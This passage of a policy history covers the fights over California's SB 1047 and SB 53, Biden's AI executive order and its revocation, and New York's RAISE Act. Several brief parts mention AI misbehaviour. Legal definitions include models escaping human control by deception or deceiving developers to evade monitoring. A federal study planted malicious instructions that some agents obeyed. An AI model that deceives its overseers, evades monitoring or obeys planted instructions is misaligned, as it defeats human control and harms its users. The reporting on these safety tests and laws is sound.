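Only Democrats authored the bill, and that alone could have discouraged some Republicans from supporting it. But most Republicans in Sacramento would probably have opposed a new state board and new corporate penalties no matter who sponsored them. The roll call is consistent with both explanations.

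### Who supported it and who opposed it

The sponsors came from different parts of the left and the safety movement. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The last group's director, Teri Olle, sounded little like an effective altruist when she complained in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) that Big Tech had for decades "put profits over the public interest." The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it.

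Two of the most prominent Donald Trump supporters in technology took opposite sides on the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building models likely to cross the bill's threshold, announced his support in late August, while Marc Andreessen's venture firm was fighting it. Both men had endorsed Trump in July.

In July, Anthropic asked for substantial changes to the bill. After the amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," as ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported. He added that the company was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill worrying. Amodei had not asked Newsom to sign the bill, though supporters treated the letter as an endorsement.

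OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Fortune (2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in a letter to Wiener that the federal government should set rules on frontier models. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

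The most damaging opposition may have come from Wiener's own party. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, whose San Francisco seat Wiener later ran for, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed." Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener opposing it, then joined seven other California Democrats in the House in asking Newsom to veto it. Lofgren had sought more money for the federal AI Safety Institute earlier that year, but she thought that the science of testing models was too young to support legal duties, and that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes while neglecting misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. London Breed, the Democratic mayor of San Francisco, also opposed the bill.

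These Democrats gave Newsom political cover to veto a bill that had passed with large Democratic majorities, since they included the most powerful Democrat in California's congressional delegation.

### Open models, start-ups and speculative risk

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights and can't recall them afterward. Maginative explained that critics feared the bill would make such releases too risky, because developers might be liable for what strangers did with their models. Meta, for example, could train a model to refuse requests about weapons, and a user could cheaply remove that training. Under the bill, the altered copy would still have been a derivative of Meta's model, and Meta would have had to take reasonable care to keep it from enabling a critical harm.

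Wiener's amendments addressed some of the open-source developers' objections. The amended bill did not require developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control, and it made anyone who spent more than $10 million on large-scale fine-tuning responsible for the result. But if a model could help someone kill thousands of people and its safeguards were easy to remove, the bill would probably have prohibited releasing its weights. Supporters thought this was correct. Many open-source developers thought the benefits of open release justified more risk than the bill allowed, and no amendment could have satisfied both groups.

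The argument that the bill would hurt start-ups was weaker when it was about direct costs. Few start-ups spend $100 million on training a single model, and an analysis for the California State Assembly's privacy committee concluded that the bill did not create exorbitant costs for those that wanted to train large ones. A better version of the argument is that the bill could hurt start-ups indirectly, since many build products on open models that they get free from larger companies and would suffer if Meta stopped releasing them. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) said the bill would have endangered California's place as the global center of innovation. Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, since it would apply to anyone doing business in the state.

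Other opponents considered the risks speculative. Wiener responded, ABC News reported, that anyone who truly believed this had no reason to mind the bill. That was not quite right, because audits and legal advice cost money even when a model is harmless, and a company can't know in advance what a court will consider an unreasonable risk. Wiener made a stronger argument when he told TechCrunch, in remarks quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, that government had a history of waiting for technology to do harm and then wringing its hands. The evidence also shifted toward his position in 2025, when both Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help amateurs make biological weapons.

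### Disputed claims and disputed polls

In the summer of 2024, a claim spread among founders that the bill could send them to jail if someone misused their software. Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator in July and accused them of making inaccurate claims, including this one. The claim's only basis was a clause requiring developers to make certain statements to the state under penalty of perjury, so an executive who knowingly lied could in principle have faced prosecution. No version of the bill made it a crime to fail to foresee misuse. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August.

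Critics also questioned the motives of the bill's backers. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools and might have found customers among developers who had to comply with the bill. Opponents accused him of regulatory capture, as they had already accused Open Philanthropy. He gave up his stake after the criticism.

Supporters exaggerated as well. Wiener's office called the Assembly vote bipartisan in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, although only two Republicans had voted yes. Wiener also called the bill "light touch." That was fair compared with the licensing system that Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed in Congress, because SB 1047 did not require developers to get government permission before releasing a model. But the phrase is hard to reconcile with the bill's annual audits and its ban on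 releasing some models.

Both sides commissioned polls, and each poll's wording favored the side that paid for it. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found in July that 59% of Californians supported the bill and 20% opposed it. Its description of the bill emphasized safety testing and liability for catastrophes. The Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favor and 46% against. It told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not follow orders from state bureaucrats, which was misleading about nearly every small start-up in California.

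Few respondents could have known much about SB 1047 before the interviewer described it. The polls suggest that Californians liked safety tests and disliked bureaucrats fining small companies, but they are poor evidence of what voters thought of this bill. Wiener could not have shown Newsom that a veto would lose him votes.

### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting or given it sensitive data. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about AI systems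 that could keep pace with the technology.

In his veto message, Newsom disagreed with opponents who saw no problem to solve and with those who thought California had no role in regulating national security risks. A California-only approach "may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He did not mention effective altruism or either political party.

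Newsom's first objection has some merit, because the state agency could have lowered the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum, so the law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less to train. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model and put the cost of its final training run at under $6 million. But this objection supports a broader bill, and most opponents had wanted a narrower one or none. In a reply quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

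The second objection fits other kinds of AI regulation better. It makes sense to regulate an employer's use of a hiring tool if the worry is bias. But a model that could help someone design a pathogen is dangerous because of what it can do, and it keeps that ability even if its developer sells it for writing emails.

Newsom probably had other reasons for the veto. At a technology conference in mid-September he said he worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source development. He noted in the veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, whose growth matters to the state's budget. But he was willing to regulate AI, and had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. On the day of the veto he also appointed a group of experts to advise on guardrails for AI. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist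 who had publicly opposed SB 1047.

The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate were enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short of the 54 required. The Legislature had not overridden a veto in more than 40 years and did not try to override this one.

### What the fight changed

On the day of the veto, the bill's three sponsors claimed in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that it had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. Losing campaigns often make such claims, but it was true that few politicians outside California had taken a public position on a frontier AI bill before SB 1047, and that several national figures now had.

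The fight also gave the industry practice at working together. OpenAI, Google and Meta compete, and start-up investors often disagree with all three about regulation, but in 2024 all of them opposed SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz later helped finance a super PAC that opposed candidates who favored state AI rules. SB 1047 may have encouraged that decision, though by then similar bills in other states had also given the firm reasons to worry.

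SB 1047 did little to make AI safety a Democratic issue in 2024. Democrats wrote the bill and supplied nearly all its votes, but Democrats also led the public opposition and a Democratic governor vetoed it, so party affiliation can't explain its defeat. The bill did associate AI safety with California, which over time could also lead people to see the issue as Democratic. A Republican elsewhere who knew only that Sacramento had passed a bill to regulate the country's leading AI companies had reason to be suspicious.

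The clearest effect was on how advocates drafted the next bill. Wiener waited for the report from Newsom's experts and used its recommendations in SB 53, a transparency law that Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 left out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and liability for harm. Anthropic, which had been ambivalent about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53, saying that it relied on disclosure instead of the prescriptive technical mandates that had plagued the previous year's effort.

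## The Biden executive order and its revocation

On October 30, 2023, eleven months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. The order imposed duties on developers of frontier models without new legislation. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

Neil Chilson, a critic of the order and a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, analyzed it for a House subcommittee in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He counted just under 20,000 words, which made it the third-longest executive order in American history, and 136 separate tasks for federal agencies. Only a minority of those tasks concerned frontier models.

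### What frontier developers had to report

Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were models that made it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, models that automatically found and exploited software flaws, and models that could escape human control by deception.

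Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries to find flaws. NIST, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and the use of software to influence events.

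The duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 later used the same figure but added a minimum training cost of $100 million. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order's threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report their clusters' location and computing power. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would take about 12 days to train a model that crossed the main threshold. No publicly known model had crossed that threshold when Biden signed the order. The Commerce Department could change the figures.

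Biden's order required much less of developers than SB 1047 did. They did not need a license, an outside audit or a way to shut their models down, and they could release a model that had done badly in tests as long as they reported the results.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry to meet defense needs. A separate provision was meant to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. It relied on emergency powers to counter malicious hacking and built on an order Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office.

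The order gave the work on testing to NIST, with a deadline of 270 days. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute, which the order did not mention, inside NIST to do much of this work. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London two days after Biden signed the order. The institute could not compel companies to cooperate, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their new models before and after release, and it tested models from both that autumn.

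### Equity, labor and civil rights

Most of the order was about other subjects. Section 6 asked the Labor Department for principles employers could follow to limit AI's harm to workers. Section 7, "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights," dealt with discrimination by software used in policing, public benefits, hiring and housing. A later section called for "equity principles" in medical AI. Biden also wrote that AI policy had to be consistent with his administration's dedication to equity, and cited his earlier order on racial equity.

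None of these provisions set conditions for training or releasing a frontier model. A president could have deleted either them or the reporting rules and kept the other. But the two subjects overlapped in the order's definition of red-teaming, which gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of what testers should look for. Conservatives who feared that federal safety tests would become tests of political opinion could cite that phrase. Harris encouraged the same reading in London, where she argued that AI safety had to include harms such as bias and disinformation as well as catastrophe.

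Some critics treated these other subjects as the order's main purpose. A January 2025 policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, described the order as driven by concern about "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, even though the brief itself was about the Defense Production Act and the rules on testing and reporting.

### The objections to emergency powers

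Not all Republicans rejected the order at first. At a House hearing in March 2024, the Democrat Gerald Connolly quoted witnesses whom Republicans had invited to an earlier hearing. One had called the order and the related White House guidance "important steps" on AI safety and talent. The transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2024), also records praise from the subcommittee's Republican chairwoman, Nancy Mace, for the parts of the order that strengthened the government's own AI workforce.

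Mace objected to the use of the Defense Production Act, which she called executive overreach and probably illegal. According to Axios (2023), Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chairwoman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had raised the subject in December 2023 because she thought it inconsistent of Biden to use emergency powers on AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor plants. In January 2024 the charitable arm of Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative advocacy group, sued for records on the decision, arguing that AI was "a reality, not an emergency."

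Chilson made the fullest legal case against Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. He argued that the act exists to increase production, usually by putting government contracts first in line or paying for new factories. Biden, he said, was using it to demand confidential documents from companies that might have no government contracts, and if anything the demands would discourage production. Chilson added that only Congress can make law and that it was then considering dozens of AI bills. He also saw no emergency, since AI had been improving for decades, the United States was ahead, and the order itself imposed its duties on an "ongoing" basis.

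Mace and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute added practical objections. Mace warned that a federal collection of companies' secrets could serve as a target list for foreign hackers, and that developers might move abroad. Thierer thought the order treated AI services as guilty until proven innocent. He preferred to apply existing law sector by sector, as Congress and the Clinton administration had done with the early internet.

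The administration replied that the threat to national security justified using the act, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), a repost of a Politico report. When the Republican Jay Obernolte pressed Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on the point in June 2024, she cited other uses of the act, such as for semiconductors. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) complained that this was no defense. Chilson's argument about the law's purpose was serious, but his argument about the missing emergency was weaker, because the act lets the president demand information from industry and most of its powers do not require a declared emergency. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

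Republicans could oppose the order without opposing testing. Obernolte had asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute that same year. According to the Utah Attorney General, Republican attorneys general from 20 states told Raimondo in February 2024 that they shared "the goal of safe, trustworthy AI" but wanted the rules to come from Congress rather than "executive fiat."

But the attorneys general also warned in the same letter that the administration could use its control over AI for political ends, such as censoring answers it considered disinformation. Conservative media took up this argument. RedState's *Republican Attorneys General Rip Biden Executive Order to Promote 'Equity'* (2024) presented the letter as a protest against equity, although much of it concerned mandatory testing and reporting.

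### The pledge, the platform and the venture capitalists

Trump had made the same connection two months earlier, at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* quoted him promising to cancel the order and to ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens" on his first day in office. He also claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary had used AI to censor political speech. The order gave no one the power to censor, though it listed disinformation among the harms AI could make worse.

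The pledge then became party policy. The Republican National Committee's executive committee approved the 2024 platform on July 8, and convention delegates adopted it a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The platform called for repeal of a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" (Fortune, 2024). It promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" in its place. The complaint about innovation could apply to the order's reporting rules, but the one about left-wing ideas fits the equity sections much better. The AI plank did not mention the Defense Production Act, the subject of the main objection in Congress.

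Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Trump the day after the delegates voted. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), published that month, they had called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and said their firm's political work was solely to defend such companies. In a 90-minute podcast, they gave three main reasons for choosing Trump, which Hetzner (2024) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*.

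Andreessen's "final straw" was a Biden proposal to tax the unrealized gains of people worth more than $100 million. He thought it would force founders to sell shares in companies that had not yet made them any cash, and would end venture capital. His next objection was that the executive order would create "an OPEC of AI," a cartel of the few companies able to comply. He also said administration officials had told the two men that the government could classify whole areas of mathematics, as it had once classified parts of physics, if it thought AI was going in a bad direction. The two men's last objection was to the administration's treatment of cryptocurrency, in which their firm had invested heavily.

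The cartel argument makes more sense as a prediction that reporting would lead to licensing than as a description of section 4.2, since start-ups far below the section's threshold had nothing to report. The alleged remarks about mathematics, for which Andreessen was the source, would have made that prediction more believable to him. But a tax and a dispute over crypto gave the pair ample reason to leave the Democrats even if Biden had never signed anything on AI. The pair also cannot have caused the repeal pledge, since Trump had made it seven months earlier.

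Thierer blamed Biden for the partisan turn. The R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* quotes him saying that the order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed bipartisan work in Congress. The order plausibly did politicize the issue, because a presidential order gives the other party's candidate something to repeal. But the claim that it derailed bipartisan work is hard to reconcile with the joint House task force on AI, which the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader set up almost four months after Biden signed the order.

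### Three days in January and a speech in Paris

Trump kept his promise within hours of taking office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the AI order along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda. In the introduction, Trump complained of diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

A second order, issued on January 23, called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and made it national policy to sustain American AI dominance (Federal Register, 2025). It directed Trump's advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, have agencies suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days. The order did not mention frontier models or catastrophic risk. It kept Biden's legal definition of AI, which Chilson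 had criticized as broad enough to cover financial software from the 1980s. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors AI safeguards, called the order a "placeholder," according to Fortune (2025).

Vice President JD Vance gave the new policy its slogan in his speech at the Paris summit on February 11. He contrasted opportunity with safety and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. The Journal reported that he criticized Biden's administration as too averse to risk and referred derisively to Harris's speech at the time of the first summit. This tied the word "safety" to Biden and Harris, the two Democrats Trump had run against.

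Vance's actual position was less sweeping. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (Mintz, 2025) lists his four priorities as American technological leadership, light regulation, freedom from ideological bias, and growth that helps workers. He also said he did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window," a remark that *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quoted approvingly for a conservative audience. He advised listeners to be suspicious when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, the same regulatory capture argument that critics of Open Philanthropy had been making since 2023.

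The action plan, *Winning the Race*, came out on July 23, 2025. Most of its more than 90 recommendations were about removing regulations, building data centers and exporting American technology. It criticized Biden's order as the beginning of an onerous regulatory regime, and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. But it also recommended that the government test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It proposed research into how models work and how to control them, and stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These proposals would have been hard to predict from Vance's speech, and several resemble parts of section 4 of Biden's order.

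### What ended and what survived

Revoking an order stops the work it directs but does not undo reports agencies have already published or regulations they have issued under other laws. Much of Biden's order set tasks with 2024 deadlines, so agencies had finished many of them before Trump took office.

| Provision | State in January 2025 | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on frontier models and large clusters | Commerce had begun to demand reports and proposed a permanent quarterly rule | Ended, with no final rule |
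| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Proposed rule only | Biden's mandate ended, but the national emergency over hacking remained in effect |
| NIST guidance on generative AI and secure software | Complete | Still voluntary; the action plan called for changes to NIST's underlying risk framework |
| Guidance on misuse of dual-use models | Two drafts from the AI Safety Institute | Passed to the institute's successor |
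| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Framework complete | Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, and the action plan sought stricter enforcement |
| Study of open-weight models | Complete; advised monitoring instead of restrictions | The action plan encouraged open models |
| Homeland Security's AI safety board | Active | The department dismissed its advisory committees' members in January 2025 |
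| National security memorandum on AI | Biden had signed it in October 2024 | Not on the January 20 revocation list, but subject to a general review |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Two White House memos in force | New memos in April 2025 kept chief AI officers and safeguards for high-impact uses |
| Workers, equity and civil rights | Mostly reports and guidance, plus a final rule on discrimination in health programs | Agencies withdrew some guidance; repeal of the health rule would require a separate rulemaking |

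Only the first provision in the table placed a direct legal duty on frontier developers, and the revocation ended it entirely. Fortune described it as the only major part of the order still in operation at the time. Companies no longer had to tell federal officials that they were training a very large model or how it had performed in dangerous-capability tests.

### From safety institute to standards center

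The AI Safety Institute survived the order's revocation because the Commerce Department had created it and the order had never mentioned it. For several months its future was unclear. Its director left in February 2025, and its staff were not part of the American delegation to the AI summit in Paris. In March, Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it sought in the institute's outside research partners and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias."

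On June 3, 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center remained inside NIST and kept its main job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. In line with the administration's priorities, Lutnick also assigned it to examine foreign AI systems for security flaws and hidden influence, and to resist foreign regulation of American companies.

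CAISI works on both American and foreign models. In September 2025 it published a study of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For the study, the center built agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and planted malicious instructions in the material they were working with. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on leading American models. In January 2026 the center asked the public for advice on securing AI agents more generally. Both projects addressed technical safety questions that the old institute could have taken up.

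### Party label or routine change of government

The way Trump revoked the order looks routine. New presidents regularly cancel their predecessors' orders, and Trump's list of 78 included three that Biden had issued in 2021 to cancel Trump's own orders. The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reported that Trump told a crowd he would cancel "every single Biden policy" within hours of his inauguration.

Neither president canceled all of his predecessor's orders, however. Biden left in place Trump's two orders on AI, from 2019 and 2020. Until July 2025, Trump kept an order that Biden had signed six days before leaving office to speed the construction of AI data centers. Trump had also singled out Executive Order 14110 by name more than a year before he could revoke it. The routine practice of revoking a predecessor's orders helps explain why the repeal was so quick and easy, but not why Trump chose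 this order for a campaign promise.

Concerns about free speech and equity probably influenced that choice more than concerns about frontier models. Trump talked about censorship, and the platform referred to left-wing ideas. Neither mentioned biological weapons or loss of control, and there is no sign that Trump had objected to testing for them. The reporting rules also had determined opponents, but their complaints about cost, secrecy and presidential power were mostly ordinary disagreements about regulation, and many of them would have objected to the same rules under a Republican. The objection to acting without Congress was less consistent. In December 2025, after Republican lawmakers had failed to block state AI laws by statute, Trump signed an order against those laws, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

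The best evidence of partisan coding is the removal of the word "safety" from the institute's name. Obernolte's bill to establish the institute in law already called it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability when the House Science Committee approved the bill in September 2024. Congress never passed the bill, but Lutnick gave the institute a similar new name the next year and kept most of its work. Trump signed his own order on pre-release testing in June 2026, but models had become far more capable by then, so the order can't show what he would have accepted in 2025. Still, the party label seems to be why the institute was renamed and faced some months of uncertainty, while the reporting rules would have been in danger under any president who wanted less regulation of AI companies.

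## State AI safety laws since 2025 and federal attempts to override them

After Trump ended Biden's reporting rules, state legislatures passed their own AI safety laws. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and New York and Illinois later enacted similar laws. Republican leaders in Washington began trying to override state AI laws in May 2025. Their attempts to do so by statute failed, largely because other Republicans opposed them.

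### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to write safety rules for themselves, publish them and follow them. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and Biden's order. Most of its duties fall on companies that develop such models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, each company's published "frontier AI framework" must explain, among other things, how the company tests for catastrophic risk, which results it would treat as dangerous, what safeguards it would then apply and how it protects model weights from theft. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were.

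The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

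California sets no standards for companies' safety frameworks. If a company's framework promises that outsiders will test every new model for help with biological weapons, and the company releases a model without that test, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A competitor whose framework never promised such tests could legally release a similar model without them. Any company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observed that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. That makes the law easy to obey, but a company can no longer quietly abandon a safety promise when a competitor catches up.

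SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its model until someone was hurt. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft whether or not anyone was hurt. Under SB 53, a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is harmed, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

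Large developers must also send the emergency office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. A company may use its most capable model for months before selling it, and a law covering only released models would not apply during that period. The law also protects employees who work on safety risks if they warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger.

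### What Wiener gave up

In June 2025 Newsom's experts recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match and then kept narrowing it. The California State Assembly counted 13 ways he had addressed opponents' concerns by September. He dropped the independent audits that the bill would have required from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The bill also no longer protected contractors as whistleblowers or let the attorney general change which developers it covered. A state department will instead advise the Legislature each year on which developers to cover.

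Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Even a group that had sponsored SB 1047 called the new bill, SB 53, a "weaker sequel" in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The concessions reduced the opposition but did not end it. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, said they would oppose SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further. The Chamber of Progress still opposed it.

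SB 53 leaves out smaller models, much as SB 1047 did when Newsom vetoed it. It drops the $100 million cost minimum but keeps the computing threshold, which only a few models had crossed by late 2025, according to analysts cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). DeepSeek's models fell below it, despite their poor results in federal security tests. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, probably reassured that it burdened companies less and that his own experts had recommended most of it. His office described the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would also spur innovation (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

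### How New York's RAISE Act came to resemble SB 53

Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both chambers passed it in June 2025 despite what City & State (2025) called intense last-minute lobbying by tech companies. That version was closer to SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks.

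Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, waited six months before signing the act in December 2025, on condition that the Legislature replace most of its text. New York governors often sign bills this way. The Legislature made the agreed changes in 2026, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the amended act as harmonizing directly with California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended |
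|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
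| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York kept a few rules of its own. Large developers must register with a new state office and have less time than in California to report most incidents. New York exempts the reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), as does California.

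### How the votes split by party

The California Senate first passed SB 53 in May 2025 by 37–0, with all ten Republican senators voting yes (California Legislature, 2025). But the bill then contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) records no opposition at the bill's first hearing. Wiener added the rules for frontier developers in July. When an Assembly committee considered them that month, one Republican voted yes and the other three did not vote (Plural Policy, *Vote on SB 53*, 2025).

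The full Assembly passed SB 53 on September 12 by 59–7, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The yes votes came from 55 of the chamber's 60 Democrats and four of its 20 Republicans, based on matching members' names to their parties. Even if all seven no votes came from Republicans, 36% of the Republicans who voted supported the bill, twice the share that had supported SB 1047. The Senate approved the final text the next day by 29–8, probably close to party lines.

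Republican senators supported Wiener's bill in May, but most of them evidently opposed it or did not vote in September, after he had added new duties for companies. This looks more like ordinary disagreement about regulation than a reaction to Wiener.

Republicans in New York were more willing to support a stricter bill. RAISE passed the Senate 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22. Democrats held 41 seats in the Senate and 103 in the Assembly, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members voted for it. Members of a small minority sometimes vote for a bill that will pass without them, and some may not have studied its details, but few can have thought that voting for an AI safety bill would hurt them with Republican voters.

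### Bills by Republican state legislators

The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counted nine state bills on frontier developers' safety practices. Democrats proposed four, Republicans proposed four, and one had sponsors from both parties. The total appears to include the laws of California and New York, which would mean Republicans sponsored most of the bills in other states.

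In Michigan, the Republican Sarah Lightner introduced a bill in 2025 to make large developers publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers. She also wanted yearly outside audits, which Wiener soon dropped in California. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia, a former Google employee, proposed an AI Transparency Act that would set rules on catastrophic risk and require developers to publish plans for protecting children.

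In February 2026, Axios reported that the White House had told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was categorically opposed to Fiefia's bill and considered it impossible to fix. The session ended in March without the bill becoming law. The administration didn't want states to regulate AI developers at all. Dislike of Democrats can't explain its opposition, because the bill's sponsor was a Republican in a state that Trump had won by more than 20 points. But the intervention was also a party cue, because a Utah Republican who had liked the bill in January knew by late February that voting for it meant opposing Trump.

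By October 2026 only California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI safety laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office in all three. Republicans had introduced bills about as often as Democrats, but none of their four bills had passed. Most bills fail, so four are too few to prove much, but at least in Utah, pressure from the Republican president probably contributed. The report is evidence that conservatives can support such rules, since it called mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

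### The case for one national standard

An AI company usually trains one model and sells it in every state. It can't easily make separate versions for different states, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Texans would then live under a California law written by legislators they can't vote for. Supporters of preemption think these rules should be left to Congress, which has constitutional power over interstate commerce.

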